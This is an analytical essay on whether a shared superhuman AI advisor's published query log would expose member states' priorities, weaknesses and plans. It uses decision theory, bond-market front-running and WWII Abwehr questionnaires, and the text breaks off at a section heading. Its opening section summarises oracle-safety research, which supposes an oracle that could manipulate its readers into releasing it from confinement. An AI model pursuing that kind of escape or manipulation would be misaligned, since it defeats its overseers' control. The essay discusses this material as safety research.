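# What the questions put to a shared superhuman advisor reveal about those who ask them

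## The shared advisor, its query log and the claim about questions

In the literature on advanced AI, an oracle is a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered oracles as a partial remedy for the risk that an AI well beyond human ability could steer the future by goals its makers had got wrong. Confining such a system to answering questions looked easier than giving it the right goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

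Nick Bostrom returned to oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014) and compared them with other types of AI. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on these types, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues long-range aims on its own. A pocket calculator counts as an oracle, though a very narrow one. The types differ less in power than their names suggest, because each can more or less imitate the others. Someone who wants something done can ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follow them. A state's questions could therefore cover anything it might want to do, which is why a rival would want to read them. Bostrom also warned that people could misuse an oracle that worked exactly as intended, and he thought the procedure for choosing and ordering questions and passing on the answers could matter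 a great deal.

Later technical work focused on the answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed an oracle so capable that at least one of its possible answers would get it released from confinement, and proposed two designs that would still be safe. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in rare episodes when no person sees its answer and an automatic system scores it against actual events, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers. Their low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers that its operators already believe to be harmless. In both designs, the people who ask the questions also control the system, and no outsider reads the questions.

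### Several members, one advisor

Now suppose that several states or organisations together control one oracle, the advisor, which is far more capable than any person. Each state or organisation with the right to question it is a member. The claim at issue is that a member's questions disclose its priorities, vulnerabilities and planned moves even to someone who sees none of the answers. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran Britain's double agents in the Second World War, made a similar claim about the questions Germany sent to its spies.

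No such advisor exists, but some people advocate joint control of powerful AI, and the research organisation Forethought has worked out one version in some detail. It is modelled on Intelsat, which built and managed the global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how member states governed Intelsat until it was privatised in 2001, with votes in proportion to each state's use of the system. Members contributed capital and paid for what they used, and they received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to technical information.

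Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do any intellectual work that people do. Equity would determine votes, with 52% for the United States. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), and its leaders would have access to kill switches at the data centres. Forethought says in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that the two most important gains are a monopoly on developing AGI and a check on any slide into dictatorship by the leading country.

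This plan is for building an AI, and a body that only questions one would be simpler. But partners wary enough to divide the weights among themselves would surely want to know what the others were doing with the finished system. Intelsat charged its members by use and based their votes on it. An advisor run the same way would need to measure use, so somebody would have a record of how much each member asked before the members had agreed on any rule about disclosing it.

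Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that even the most capable AI will face limits in prediction and cannot replace strategic decisions. He may well be right, but the claim about questions would still mostly hold, because a member exposes itself by asking for an answer it hopes to get, however good or bad the answer turns out to be. Members would, however, bring a mediocre advisor fewer of the questions that matter.

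### Three disclosure rules

Publishing both questions and answers is meant to stop any member from gaining a private lead, because whatever one member learns, the others learn too. But dangerous answers, such as a method for making a pathogen, also reach every member, and a forecast may change the outcome once everyone has heard it.

Keeping both confidential is meant to let members ask frankly, especially about their own weak points. But it also means the others get no warning when one member uses the advisor to prepare a move against them.

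Under questions-only publication, every member reads every question, but only the asker reads the answer. It is attractive because it warns the other members without spreading hazardous knowledge. However, any member can obtain a withheld answer by putting the published question to the advisor (a replay).

The least intuitive drawback of open answers is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes someone who asks a question-answering system for a share price one week ahead. Once other people hear the answer, their reaction may make it wrong, or it may come true only because they heard it. In a toy version, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit when nobody saw the prediction. When the public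 saw it, the company earned 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company due to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6.

The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read and stayed above zero for those that the public knew. That result follows from the set-up, because the network learned only from the unread cases. The arithmetic for that same company is more informative, since 10.5 is the only forecast that would come true if published, and it would come true because of its publication. A shared advisor that answered in public would face this choice whenever a question touched on markets, elections or war. Publishing only the questions shrinks the audience for a forecast to one member, though a powerful member acting on it could still change the outcome.

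### What the query log contains

The query log records the questions, who asked them, when and in what order. It may identify the asker only by country or as precisely as a single office, and the asker matters, since a question about grain stocks means something different from a defence ministry than from an agriculture ministry. The time of a question lets a reader match it against events, such as a troop movement the day before or a summit the week after. The asker's identity, the time, the question's length and its place in a sequence are called metadata.

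The order of questions and the follow-ups matter because each question partly depends on the answer before it. If a member asks which of four ports could take a damaged tanker, and then asks for the depth of water at two of them, the first answer probably ruled out the other two. Someone who can see the questions but not the answers can therefore still infer part of an answer from the next question.

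Context supplied by the asker is the last element and often the most informative. An advisor can do little with a question about fuel rationing unless the asker says how much fuel there is. The oracle designs described above would make members spell out still more. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle handles only questions about things the asker can specify carefully and fully, so that an automatic system can later score the answer. Their low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of permissible answers with each question, so a member that asked it to choose among five research projects would have to name all five. These requirements guard against a manipulative AI, but they would also give a rival more to read.

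*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) shows how these elements combine in an experiment with present-day systems. It sets research tasks in which an AI agent must use both a company's private documents and the open web. An adversary, itself a language model, sees the agent's web queries in order, but not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answer. In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer called Lee's Market, then moves on to a different question that contains the figure 15%. No single query looks harmful, but together they let the adversary infer that 15% was the answer the agent had been looking for, and so that the retailer's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. Leakage from fragments that look harmless individually is usually called the mosaic effect.

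### Four things a reader might infer

Priorities are what a member cares about most, and a reader would look for them in the volume and persistence of its questions. Vulnerabilities are the ways it could be harmed. Planned moves are actions it has decided on or is seriously preparing. The fourth category, what the asker already knows, is easy to overlook and is found in the premises of its questions. A member that asks how to repair a particular flaw in a rival's radar shows every reader that it knows of the flaw.

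Priorities, planned moves, prior knowledge and vulnerabilities call for different standards of proof. Priorities and planned moves are matters of intention, which covers what a member wants, fears or plans to do, but not what it is able to do. Prior knowledge is a matter of fact, and an asker may state it outright. Vulnerabilities fall between the two, because a question may reflect a real weakness or only the fear of one.

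Gurung and colleagues draw related distinctions. They test whether the adversary can work out the questions behind the agent's research, whether it can answer private questions when prompted with them, and whether it can make true claims about the private documents without prompting. They call the first of these intent leakage, but by intent they mean only what the agent is trying to find out. Working out what the company plans to do with the answers would take a further inference.

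### Five questions from one member

The log below is invented. In it, a coastal state, one of several members sharing the advisor, asks five questions over eleven days. Two interpretations appear beside each question.

| When | Question | Hostile reading | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:40 | How much of the freight through the strait could go by rail within 30 days if the strait closed? | It means to close the strait and is counting its own losses. | The transport ministry is revising an old emergency plan. |
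| 4 March, 11:05 | What kind of incident would make insurers withdraw cover from ships in the strait? | It wants to stop traffic without firing on anyone. | It wants to know which accidents to guard against. |
| 9 March, 14:20 | We hold 41 days of diesel. How could rationing stretch that to 90? | It expects a blockade in reply. | Its planners have a 90-day target and fall short of it. |
| 9 March, 15:00 | How does the plan change if the northern refinery is out of service? | It expects an attack on the refinery. | The refinery is due for repairs. |
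| 12 March, 02:15 | In which weeks of spring is fog in the strait thickest? | It is choosing a date. | Ships collide in fog. |

Together, the entries in the hostile column describe a plan in which the state stages an incident in the foggy weeks of spring, lets the insurers close the strait, and rations diesel to sit out the response. The other column's explanation is that parliament ordered a review after a tanker ran aground last winter. The five questions are not enough to show which explanation is right. The late hour of the last question is very weak evidence of a hostile plan, since officials also work late on dull reviews.

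On both readings, the state has 41 days of diesel, considers that too little, and worries about the northern refinery. A rival that never decides between them still learns of a vulnerability and a figure the state had kept to itself. It doesn't learn what move the state is planning, which is what the other members most wanted from the log. In this example, the claim holds best for the state's weaknesses and prior knowledge, and worst for its plans, which a warning system is supposed to detect.

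The mosaic effect is partly responsible. Five questions support a more detailed story than one does, but they can support several such stories. A suspicious reader will find the hostile version because it ties every question to a single purpose, but a transport ministry's review would do that equally well. A sixth question, such as how quickly a neighbour's minehunters could put to sea, might distinguish the two, because a planner worried about accidents has little use for the answer. But a member that knew its rivals were reading the log could avoid asking such a question, or add a decoy to mislead them.

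### Evidence from comparable settings

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to disclose the questions put to a shared AI advisor while withholding the answers, either in work on international AI projects or in work on logging the use of powerful AI. The closest technical parallel is a small system, described in *Synopsis* (2025), for journalists to look for trends in encrypted messages. Several parties carry out the computation jointly, and those who run the servers can see the journalists' queries. *Synopsis* gives two reasons for this. The parties already know each other and discuss ongoing investigations, and leaving the queries visible reduces the computation needed. The system could hide the queries but would take longer to run. Engineers can therefore choose whether partners see each other's questions, but the first reason for leaving them visible depends on a working relationship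 that rival states would not have.

The case for or against the claim has to come from comparable settings. The theory of inference covers when a question should shift a reader's beliefs, and by how much. The historical record includes the questionnaires that German intelligence handlers gave their agents and, from later decades, leaked lists of collection targets. Financial and government bodies have published logs of requests made to them. Experimenters have tried to infer purposes from queries to AI systems, and some real prompts from officials, state-linked users and parties to lawsuits have become public. Most of these people did not expect a rival to read what they asked. Members under questions-only publication would expect it every time, so this evidence probably overstates what their questions would disclose.

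## Why a question carries information: the theory

An answer is worth something to a decision-maker only if it could change what the decision-maker does. Ronald Howard showed how to calculate this value in *Information Value Theory* (1966). It is the result the decision-maker can expect if it chooses after hearing the answer, minus the result it can expect if it chooses now, and it is the most the decision-maker should pay to ask. If every possible answer would lead to the same choice, the value is zero. So when a member gives something up to question the advisor, the other members can infer that it still has a choice to make and that the answer could change that choice.

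### What an answer is worth

Suppose a state must decide whether to spend $20 million on extra diesel before winter. If the strait closes and the state has not bought the diesel, it loses $100 million. If the strait stays open, the diesel is wasted. The state thinks the chance of closure is 10%, so without advice it does best to buy nothing and accept an expected loss of $10 million. If the advisor could tell it for certain whether the strait would close, it would buy the diesel only when needed, at an expected cost of $2 million. The answer is therefore worth $8 million. If a closure would cost the state only $15 million, the answer would be worth nothing, even if the state still dreaded a closure, because the diesel would cost more than the loss it prevented.

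A reader of the query log can run this calculation backwards to learn something about the state's beliefs without seeing the answer. Suppose the reader knows the stakes and sees the state give up $5 million to ask. Asking makes sense only if the state puts the chance of closure between about 6% and 75%. Below that range, a warning is too unlikely to be worth $5 million, and above it, the state would do better to buy the diesel without asking.

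I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who will choose sensibly after seeing it. If questions were free and nobody read the log, a member would therefore ask about anything with the slightest bearing on its choices, and no single question would show much about its priorities. Good's proof assumes that nobody reacts to the asking. Under questions-only publication the other members do react, so asking can harm a member more than the answer helps it, even when the advisor is free.

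David Blackwell's theorem of the early 1950s gives a way to rank disclosure rules. It shows that one source of information is at least as good as another for every user, whatever the user has to decide, exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first, made by deleting or blurring parts of it. A published list of questions is a transcript with the answers deleted, so a reader can never do better with the list than with the transcript. If the publisher also removes names and times, the reader does no better and usually does worse. But the ranking assumes that the questions stay the same under every rule, and members would ask differently once they knew what the others could see.

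People also ask questions that have no bearing on a choice. An official may ask out of curiosity, especially when the advisor is superhuman. A ministry may ask about grain stocks every quarter only because a procedure written years ago requires it. A government that has already settled on a course may want an authoritative answer to show its parliament. An observer who sees this last kind of question would be right to conclude that the government is thinking of acting, but wrong to conclude that it is undecided and that diplomacy might still dissuade it.

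Howard's calculation also assumes that the asker is a single decision-maker who pays for their own questions. In a ministry, the official who asks rarely pays, so even an expensive question may reflect that official's caution rather than a decision the government faces.

### How far one question should move a reader

How much a question should change a reader's mind depends on who else would have asked it. Bayes' rule makes this exact, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

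posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds, before seeing the question, that the asker has a given plan. The posterior odds are the reader's odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the question is if the asker has the plan than if the asker does not.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a member plans a blockade. The member then asks how quickly a neighbour's minehunters could put to sea. The reader estimates that a member planning a blockade would ask this with probability 0.6, and a member with no such plan with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the odds of a planned blockade rise from 1:9 to 12:9, a probability of about 57%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such members, 100 plan a blockade, and 60 of them ask the question. Of the 900 with no such plan, 45 ask it. So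 60 of the 105 askers, or about 57%, plan a blockade.

If the member then asks a second, independent question with a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds rise to 60 to 9, or 87%. This result depends heavily on the starting probability. Had the reader begun at 1%, the first question would have brought it to only 11%, and a reader who applied such a test to every question in the log would raise many false alarms.

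The 0.05 is the least reliable number here. If members without a plan actually ask the question with probability 0.15, the first posterior drops from 57% to 31%. A similar error in the 0.6 for planners matters less, since raising it to 0.9 lifts the posterior only to 67%. An intelligence analyst who has studied blockades may have a fair idea of what a planner would ask. But to estimate the 0.05, the analyst has to know what transport ministries ask about in a quiet year, and few intelligence services have had reason to find out. The suspicious reader of the five questions about the strait never tried to estimate that probability.

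Not asking is also evidence, though weaker in this example. The probability of not asking the minehunter question is 0.4 for a planner and 0.95 for other members. If a member doesn't ask it, the reader's estimate of the probability that the member is a planner falls from 10% to about 4%.

### Follow-ups and silences

The 87% depends on the second question being independent of the first, which means that among members with the same intentions, those who asked the first question are no more likely than the rest to ask the second. Questions in a real log are seldom independent in this way. The coastal state, for example, asked about stretching its diesel and, forty minutes later, about the loss of its northern refinery. A member that asked the first question, whatever its reason, might well go on to ask the second.

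Suppose a planner asks the second question with probability 0.5 and other members ask it with probability 0.1, which gives the likelihood ratio of 5. But if the second question is a natural follow-up to the first, members without a plan who have asked the first might ask the second with probability 0.4. The ratio for the second question is then 0.5 divided by 0.4, or 1.25, and the final probability is 62% instead of 87%. A reader who treats ten follow-ups as ten separate pieces of evidence will become almost certain, even though together they may provide only as much evidence as one or two separate questions.

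Dependence between questions occasionally strengthens the evidence instead. Many members might ask about fog and many might ask about minehunters, but hardly any member without a plan would ask about both. The pair is then stronger evidence of a plan than the two separate ratios imply. This is the mosaic effect in terms of probability. To allow for it, a reader has to judge combinations of questions, with even less experience to go on than for single questions.

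A topic that drops out of the log is harder to interpret. Suppose a member has asked about ship insurance every week since January and stops in April. By Howard's reasoning, more answers would no longer change its choice, but that is true whether it has decided to act or dropped the idea. It may also have moved the work to a system with no published log. If planners stop with probability 0.5 and other members with probability 0.25, the silence doubles the odds that a member has a plan. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb in secret. Fission had been among the busiest subjects in physics, so the silence had no good innocent explanation. Members' interest in ship insurance comes and goes for many reasons, so a gap there would be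 much weaker evidence of a plan.

### When the asker knows that others are reading

So far the members have asked as they would if the log were private. Now suppose members without a blockade plan sometimes ask the minehunter question as a decoy, raising their rate from 0.05 to 0.3. The likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 2, and the first posterior falls from 57% to 18%. If their rate reached 0.6, the question would carry no information and the reader's estimate would stay at 10%. Economists call this pooling, because askers with different intentions send the same message and the reader can't tell them apart.

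In this arithmetic, the decoys that protect a planner come from members that have no plan. If members send decoys only when they have something to hide, readers will learn the habit and treat a burst of odd questions as evidence. Members must therefore send decoys routinely, even in years when they have no secret worth protecting. If a planner buries its blockade question among questions about wheat, it takes up the reader's time but doesn't change the blockade question's likelihood ratio.

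Whether members would keep up such a practice depends on what they give up by asking a question. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), studied what a message can convey when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and has different interests from the receiver. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In the standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The receiver tries to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount. The number might stand for a state's readiness to fight, which the state would like its rivals to overestimate. If the state wants the guess to be 0.1 too high, its rivals can learn at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. If it wants the guess to be 0.25 or more too high, they learn nothing, because they rightly ignore whatever it tells them.

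A question to the advisor is not quite cheap talk, because the asker also wants the answer. A planner that stays silent to avoid suspicion goes without that answer. But when questions are free, other members can easily ask what a planner would ask, and rival states have many reasons to mislead each other. Free questions would therefore tend towards pooling, where planners and other members ask the same things, on exactly the subjects that readers care about most.

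With a quota, each decoy displaces a real question. Suppose each member may ask 20 questions a month and the rates above are monthly. Raising its rate for a single sensitive question from 0.05 to 0.3 takes only a quarter of a question a month from a member's quota. But a member can't know years in advance which plan it will want to hide, and the same cover for 40 sensitive questions would use ten questions a month, half its allowance. The quota also discourages idle questions, so members without a plan ask about minehunters less often. Both effects make the log easier to interpret. Charging money, as Intelsat did for satellite time, would have less effect, because a government able to share in such an advisor could easily afford the fees.

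Traders face a similar problem, because others can learn from their orders. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) models investors who have researched an asset and rivals who know only what those investors ordered in the past. The investors randomise their orders to confuse the rivals, unless the rivals' information about the orders is too imprecise to make this worthwhile. In the model, more accurate information about the orders can leave the rivals worse off. Similarly, if a log of questions to the advisor identified the office behind each one, offices might send so many decoy questions that readers would learn less from it than from a log that named only the country.

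### Hiding an answer among the questions

Some decoy questions hide the answer the asker is looking for but not the asker's plan. *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) contains the closest formal match to publishing only the questions. In its model, a learner looks for a number by asking a database questions with two possible answers. An adversary sees the questions but not the responses, and tries to work out the number.

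For example, a member may want to know how many days, from 1 to 64, its ports could keep working under a blockade. The fastest method is to halve the range with each question, which finds the number in six. The member first asks whether the number is more than 32 and, if it is, whether it is more than 48. Someone who sees only the questions can tell from the second that the first answer was yes, and by the sixth has narrowed the number to two possibilities.

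The member can defend itself by asking more questions. It first asks about 16, 32 and 48, whatever the answers, so it learns which quarter of the range is right without revealing this to the reader. It then searches that quarter, and each time it asks a question there, it asks the matching question in the other three. This takes 19 questions instead of six and leaves the reader with four equally likely places to look. Tsitsiklis and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of questions needed for a given degree of privacy, and they construct strategies that come within a fixed number of questions of the best possible. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) extends the analysis to an adversary that knows the learner's whole strategy. It finds that the best sequence has distinct phases, some only for learning and others for both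 learning and concealment.

So a questioner can conceal the number even from a reader who knows the trick, but doing so takes more questions. Two features of the model limit how far this applies to a shared advisor. First, the subject of the questions remains visible, and 19 questions about surviving a blockade show a member's worry more clearly than six do. Second, the model's adversary never obtains the responses, whereas a member of a shared advisor could obtain them by asking the same questions again.

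### Asking for a price in the bond market

In bond markets, asking is costly because other people hear the question. Most bonds trade over the counter, meaning an investor deals directly with a dealer, usually a bank, instead of through an exchange. On an electronic platform, the investor sends a request for quote to several dealers at once. Fermanian, Guéant and Pu (2015) describe how this worked on Bloomberg's platform in *The behavior of dealers and clients on the European corporate bond market*. The client chose up to six dealers and told them which bond it wanted to trade, how much, and whether it was buying or selling. The dealers knew who the client was and how many dealers it had asked, but they didn't see each other's quotes. The client could take the best price or decline to trade, and every dealer that had quoted found out whether a trade took place.

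A dealer that is asked for a price but loses the trade still knows which investor wants to sell which bond. It can sell its own holdings of that bond before the winning dealer resells what it bought, a practice economists call front-running. These sales push the price down, and because the winning dealer expects this, it offers the client less.

Baldauf and Mollner (2024) model this problem in *Competition and Information Leakage*. Contacting one more dealer increases competition and the chance of finding someone who wants the other side of the trade, but it also lets one more party know about the trade. Front-running follows from the dealers' incentives rather than being assumed as a fixed cost. The model explains why large investors limit both how many dealers they contact and how much they tell them. In the model, the client does best to reveal nothing about whether it is buying or selling,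 and to ask every dealer it contacts for both a buying and a selling price.

The figures below are invented and much simpler than the model, but they show how the two forces interact. They give a seller's costs in pence per £100 of bonds. Each losing dealer costs the seller 10p if the dealer knows the client is selling, and 3p if it has to guess.

| Dealers asked | Winning dealer's margin | Leakage, direction known | Total, direction known | Total, direction hidden |
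|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 33 |
| 3 | 22 | 20 | 42 | 28 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 48 | 27 |
| 5 | 16 | 40 | 56 | 28 |

A client that reveals its direction should ask only two dealers, while one that hides it should ask four and pays 27p instead of 40p.

Real investors contact few dealers. Yueshen and Zou (2023), in *Less Is More*, cite evidence that a third of the corporate bond customers in one sample contacted a single dealer, and that the average customer for currency forwards traded with 1.8 dealers out of more than 200. But leakage need not be the reason. In Yueshen and Zou's model nobody has private information, and customers still limit their contacts, because a dealer facing many competitors puts less effort into serving them. Wang (2023), in *The limits of multi-dealer platforms*, gets a similar result from a model in which dealers ignore requests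 when they expect too much competition. The customer in that model contacts exactly two dealers. Contacting more dealers may even help to hide what a customer knows, and Zou (2023), in slides titled *Less is more*, calls the overall effect on information ambiguous.

The second habit, hiding the direction of a trade, is better evidence of leakage, because customers in those two models have no reason to conceal whether they are buying or selling. *Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection* (Pinter, Wang and Zou, 2022) cites a report that requests for two-sided prices on interest rate swaps at Tradeweb, a large trading platform, rose by 510% in 2017 as traders tried to hide their intentions. The figure covers a single platform and the base is unstated, but it shows professionals making some effort to keep their questions from revealing their plans.

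### From dealers to an advisor

The advisor only answers questions, whereas a dealer may also trade on them. But under questions-only publication, every other member is in the position of a losing dealer, who hears the question, gets no business from it and is free to act on it. When the coastal state disclosed that it had 41 days of diesel, a rival could have responded by hiring the tankers the state would need to get more.

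A client in the bond market accepts information leakage because each extra dealer may offer a better price. A member sharing the advisor gains nothing from extra readers of its question and can't choose how many there are. It can still choose whether to ask, how precisely to ask and how much context to supply, so members would probably ask fewer and vaguer questions and get poorer answers as a result.

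Hiding the direction also works well with an advisor. A member can ask in one question how the strait might be closed and how it might be kept open, then use only the half it needs. This would probably be easier than in the bond market, because a dealer that gives two prices must be ready to trade at either, while an advisor can add a second half to its answer with little extra work. The member would have to keep every follow-up equally balanced, which takes discipline. Even then, the question would reveal that the strait matters to the member, just as a two-sided request to a dealer reveals the bond and the amount.

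Asking repeatedly can also reveal information. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes a model by Haoxiang Zhu in which a seller approaches dealers one after another. Dealers who infer that others have already turned the seller down offer a worse price. Similarly, a member that asks the advisor the same question in three different forms suggests to every reader that it did not like the first two answers.

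A question can be valuable enough that a listener will pay to hear it. In Pinter and colleagues' model, a dealer who trades with a well-informed client learns which way the price is likely to move and profits from this in later trades with other customers. Dealers therefore compete to offer such clients better prices. In data on British government bonds, better-informed clients paid on average half a basis point (0.005 per cent) less than others. The dealer's advantage depends on the trade staying private, so in the model public disclosure gives dealers less reason to compete for it. A state that hosted the shared advisor and could secretly read its log would have a similar reason to encourage the other members to ask freely, perhaps by paying the running costs. Publishing every question to all members at once would remove that advantage.

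The biggest difference between the bond market and the advisor's case is how well readers can check their guesses. Bond clients, too, sometimes ask only to get information. Fermanian and colleagues mention such requests, and *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms* (2025) treats them as a separate class, which can only end with the client declining to trade. But a dealer that has quoted a price soon learns whether a trade followed. Fermanian and colleagues worked with nearly two years of requests to the French bank BNP Paribas, each recorded with the client's identity, the time, the bond, the amount and the outcome. A dealer can use records like these to estimate how often each client intends to trade. Readers of the advisor's log would have almost nothing against which to test their guesses of 0.6 and 0.05, because blockades are rare and a government that considers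 one and drops the idea seldom admits it afterwards.

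## How British intelligence read German questionnaires, 1940 to 1942

During the Second World War, British intelligence spent years reading the questions that the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent to its spies in Britain. By 1945 it could check the guesses it had drawn from them against what Germany had gone on to do, which readers of the advisor's log cannot do. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes the questions in detail. Masterman wrote it as a secret report in the summer of 1945, after doing this work for more than four years, and the government let him publish it 27 years later.

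MI5, the domestic security service, controlled the spies. Some had offered themselves to the British before they reached the country, and others changed sides after capture. Cowden explains in *A Pioneering Experiment* that decrypted German messages helped the British find and arrest Abwehr agents, some of whom MI5 then used as double agents. They kept reporting to the Abwehr under MI5's direction, and the Abwehr kept sending them questions by radio, in secret writing or at meetings in neutral cities such as Lisbon. An agent might also receive a questionnaire, a written list of things the Abwehr wanted to know. From January 1941, a committee of officers and officials met weekly to decide which true facts the agents could pass on. It was called the Twenty Committee because the Roman numeral for twenty, XX, is a double cross. Two MI5 officers filed and analysed everything the agents sent and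 every question they received.

Masterman listed seven advantages of this system. The fifth was that German questions gave evidence of German intentions. He reasoned that the Germans would not ask much about the defences of south-east England if they meant to land in the south-west. If they stopped asking about beach defences altogether, that would be "a clear indication that invasion projects have been abandoned".

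The British saw more than a member would see under questions-only publication, because they also wrote the answers and used them to steer later questions. If the Abwehr pressed an agent in East Anglia about troops in his own district, he could report rumours of large movements in Scotland and offer to go and look. According to Masterman, the Germans could seldom resist such an offer. MI5 could then discount a sudden German interest in Scotland, since it had planted the idea. Someone who had only the questions might have taken that interest for the first sign of an attack in the north.

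### Airfields, beaches and food

In 1941 and the first part of 1942 the Germans asked MI5's agents about 288 airfields, RAF stations and bombing ranges, and about some 85 types of aircraft. By the autumn of 1942 they had also asked about 354 factories and firms. Under B, MI5's index included the Bristol Aeroplane Company, Belfast's power station and a brick works in Llandudno. The list was too long to give much idea of where the Germans would bomb next, so Masterman looked for changes in the questions over time.

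He found one in the questions about airfields. During the Battle of Britain, the air campaign of summer and autumn 1940, most of them concerned the position and defences of fighter bases. In 1941, when the RAF began its air offensive on the Continent, the Germans shifted their questions to bomber bases. The change was real, but the British can't have learned much from it. The Luftwaffe was already attacking the fighter bases in 1940, and in 1941 the Germans were responding to Britain's own offensive.

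The questions about landing defences are a harder test, because the British did not know what Germany would do. In the autumn of 1940 the Germans asked mainly about the south-east and east of England, which was consistent with an invasion, and the agents exaggerated the defences in reply. In December the Germans asked the agent Snow about poles and wires said to stand in fields around Folkestone to stop aircraft landing. They wanted to know how high and how far apart the poles were, how strong the wire was, and later whether the wires were live. In March 1941 they asked another agent, Celery, about land mines on the coasts of five counties between Yorkshire and Sussex.

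Hitler had already postponed the invasion indefinitely in September 1940, and in October he put it off until the spring at the earliest. In December, the month of the questions about the poles, he ordered his forces to prepare to attack the Soviet Union. Anyone judging by the questions alone would have overestimated the risk of a landing that winter. The interest in landing defences did fade, as Masterman's rule about silence would predict, but months after the decision that made it pointless. Staffs probably keep collecting information for a plan that their leader might revive. The same would apply to a ministry that kept questioning the advisor about a war its government had quietly decided against.

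Masterman thought the questions about food were the clearest evidence that Germany had given up on a quick victory and was now relying on its blockade to wear Britain down. In the autumn of 1940 the Germans asked where Britain kept its food stores, and they told a Welsh agent, G.W., to try to arrange sabotage at food factories and warehouses. In the spring of 1941 they asked how much meat, butter, fat and eggs civilians were allowed, and whether people could get the amounts shown on their ration cards. By the summer they wanted to know how much food was arriving from Canada, the United States and South America, and what it cost. One of their agents, the Snark, was a domestic servant who could report little except retail prices and household complaints.

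In August 1941 a memorandum setting this out went to Home Forces, the command responsible for defending Britain against invasion. It added that the Abwehr was very concerned for its agents' safety and had told some of them to lie low. It concluded that Germany had given up any large-scale offensive against Britain that year and was saving its agents for the next. This was correct, but Germany had invaded the Soviet Union with most of its army two months earlier, and Home Forces had already reached the same view from other evidence, so the memorandum probably changed few minds.

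Between August and December that year, the Germans asked both kinds of food question. In August they sent the agent Tate elaborate questions about retail prices and stocks, and in September they asked him to investigate England's "many underground food stores". They also asked two other agents about food: Rainbow about large stocks in Oxford, and Balloon, in December, about supplies, storage and deliveries from America. MI5 ruled out bombing and sabotage as the purpose, since neither had worked against food dumps. The purpose could still have been an invasion, because a landing force would need to know where to find food, or might want to contaminate the stores with gas so that the defenders couldn't use them. It could also have been a tighter blockade, because stocks and deliveries determine how long a besieged country can hold out.

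The food questions fitted either explanation, so the British looked at other evidence and settled on the blockade. Lord Woolton, the food minister, said in January 1942 that ships would have to leave convoy work to carry troops and supplies to distant fronts, which gave Germany a reason to press the blockade harder. The Germans were also anxious to learn where British troops were sailing and how many parachutists Britain had, which suggested that they expected to be attacked. The British conclusion was right again. Germany did not invade in 1942, and its U-boats sank more shipping that year than in any other. Yet in January 1942 the German army was retreating from Moscow, and an invasion of Britain was unlikely regardless of the questions about Oxford. In terms of Bayes' rule, most of the support for the conclusion came from the prior odds.

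The questions were a better guide to what the Germans already knew than to what they planned. In February 1941 they asked the agent Tricycle whether the aircraft maker Vickers had a factory at Hawarden, near Chester. In June they told another agent, Tate, that it stood at the south-west corner of the aerodrome, a kilometre north of the village of Broughton, and asked him where the underground factory was. Without guessing what the Germans meant to do to either factory, MI5 could see that in four months they had located one and come to believe there was a second.

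### How each station asked

The Abwehr ran its agents from several stations in Germany, occupied Europe and neutral capitals. By the end of 1941 MI5 controlled agents from most of these stations, and Masterman noticed that agents from the same station received similar questions.

| Station | What it usually asked about |
|---|---|
| Hamburg | The air force, daily weather and the agent's own life; it nearly always gave agents a fixed district |
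| Lisbon and Madrid | The armed services, shipping, food, morale, and arms and raw materials from America |
| Brussels | The Dungeness peninsula, the Military Canal, the Dover to Canterbury railway and the east coast |
| Oslo | General conditions in Britain, counter-espionage and sabotage |
| Brest | Sabotage |
| Paris | General information and the weather |
| Berlin | Politics and organisation |

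Deleting the askers' names from a shared log might therefore do little to hide them. A member whose questions always began with freight and ended with diesel would soon be as recognisable as the Brussels station. Masterman's evidence doesn't prove this, because MI5 knew from the start which station ran each agent and never had to work it out from the questions. To identify an unnamed asker, a reader would need earlier questions whose author was known. Members that had ever asked under their own names would have supplied plenty of these.

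A question's meaning also depends on what the office asking it usually covers. When Brussels asked about Dungeness, just across the Channel, it may only have been covering its assigned stretch of coast. The same question from Oslo would have been much more surprising, and so better evidence of a new plan. A reader who treated all the stations as "Germany" would miss this difference, and a log that named only the country would also make it harder to see.

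### Tricycle's American questionnaire

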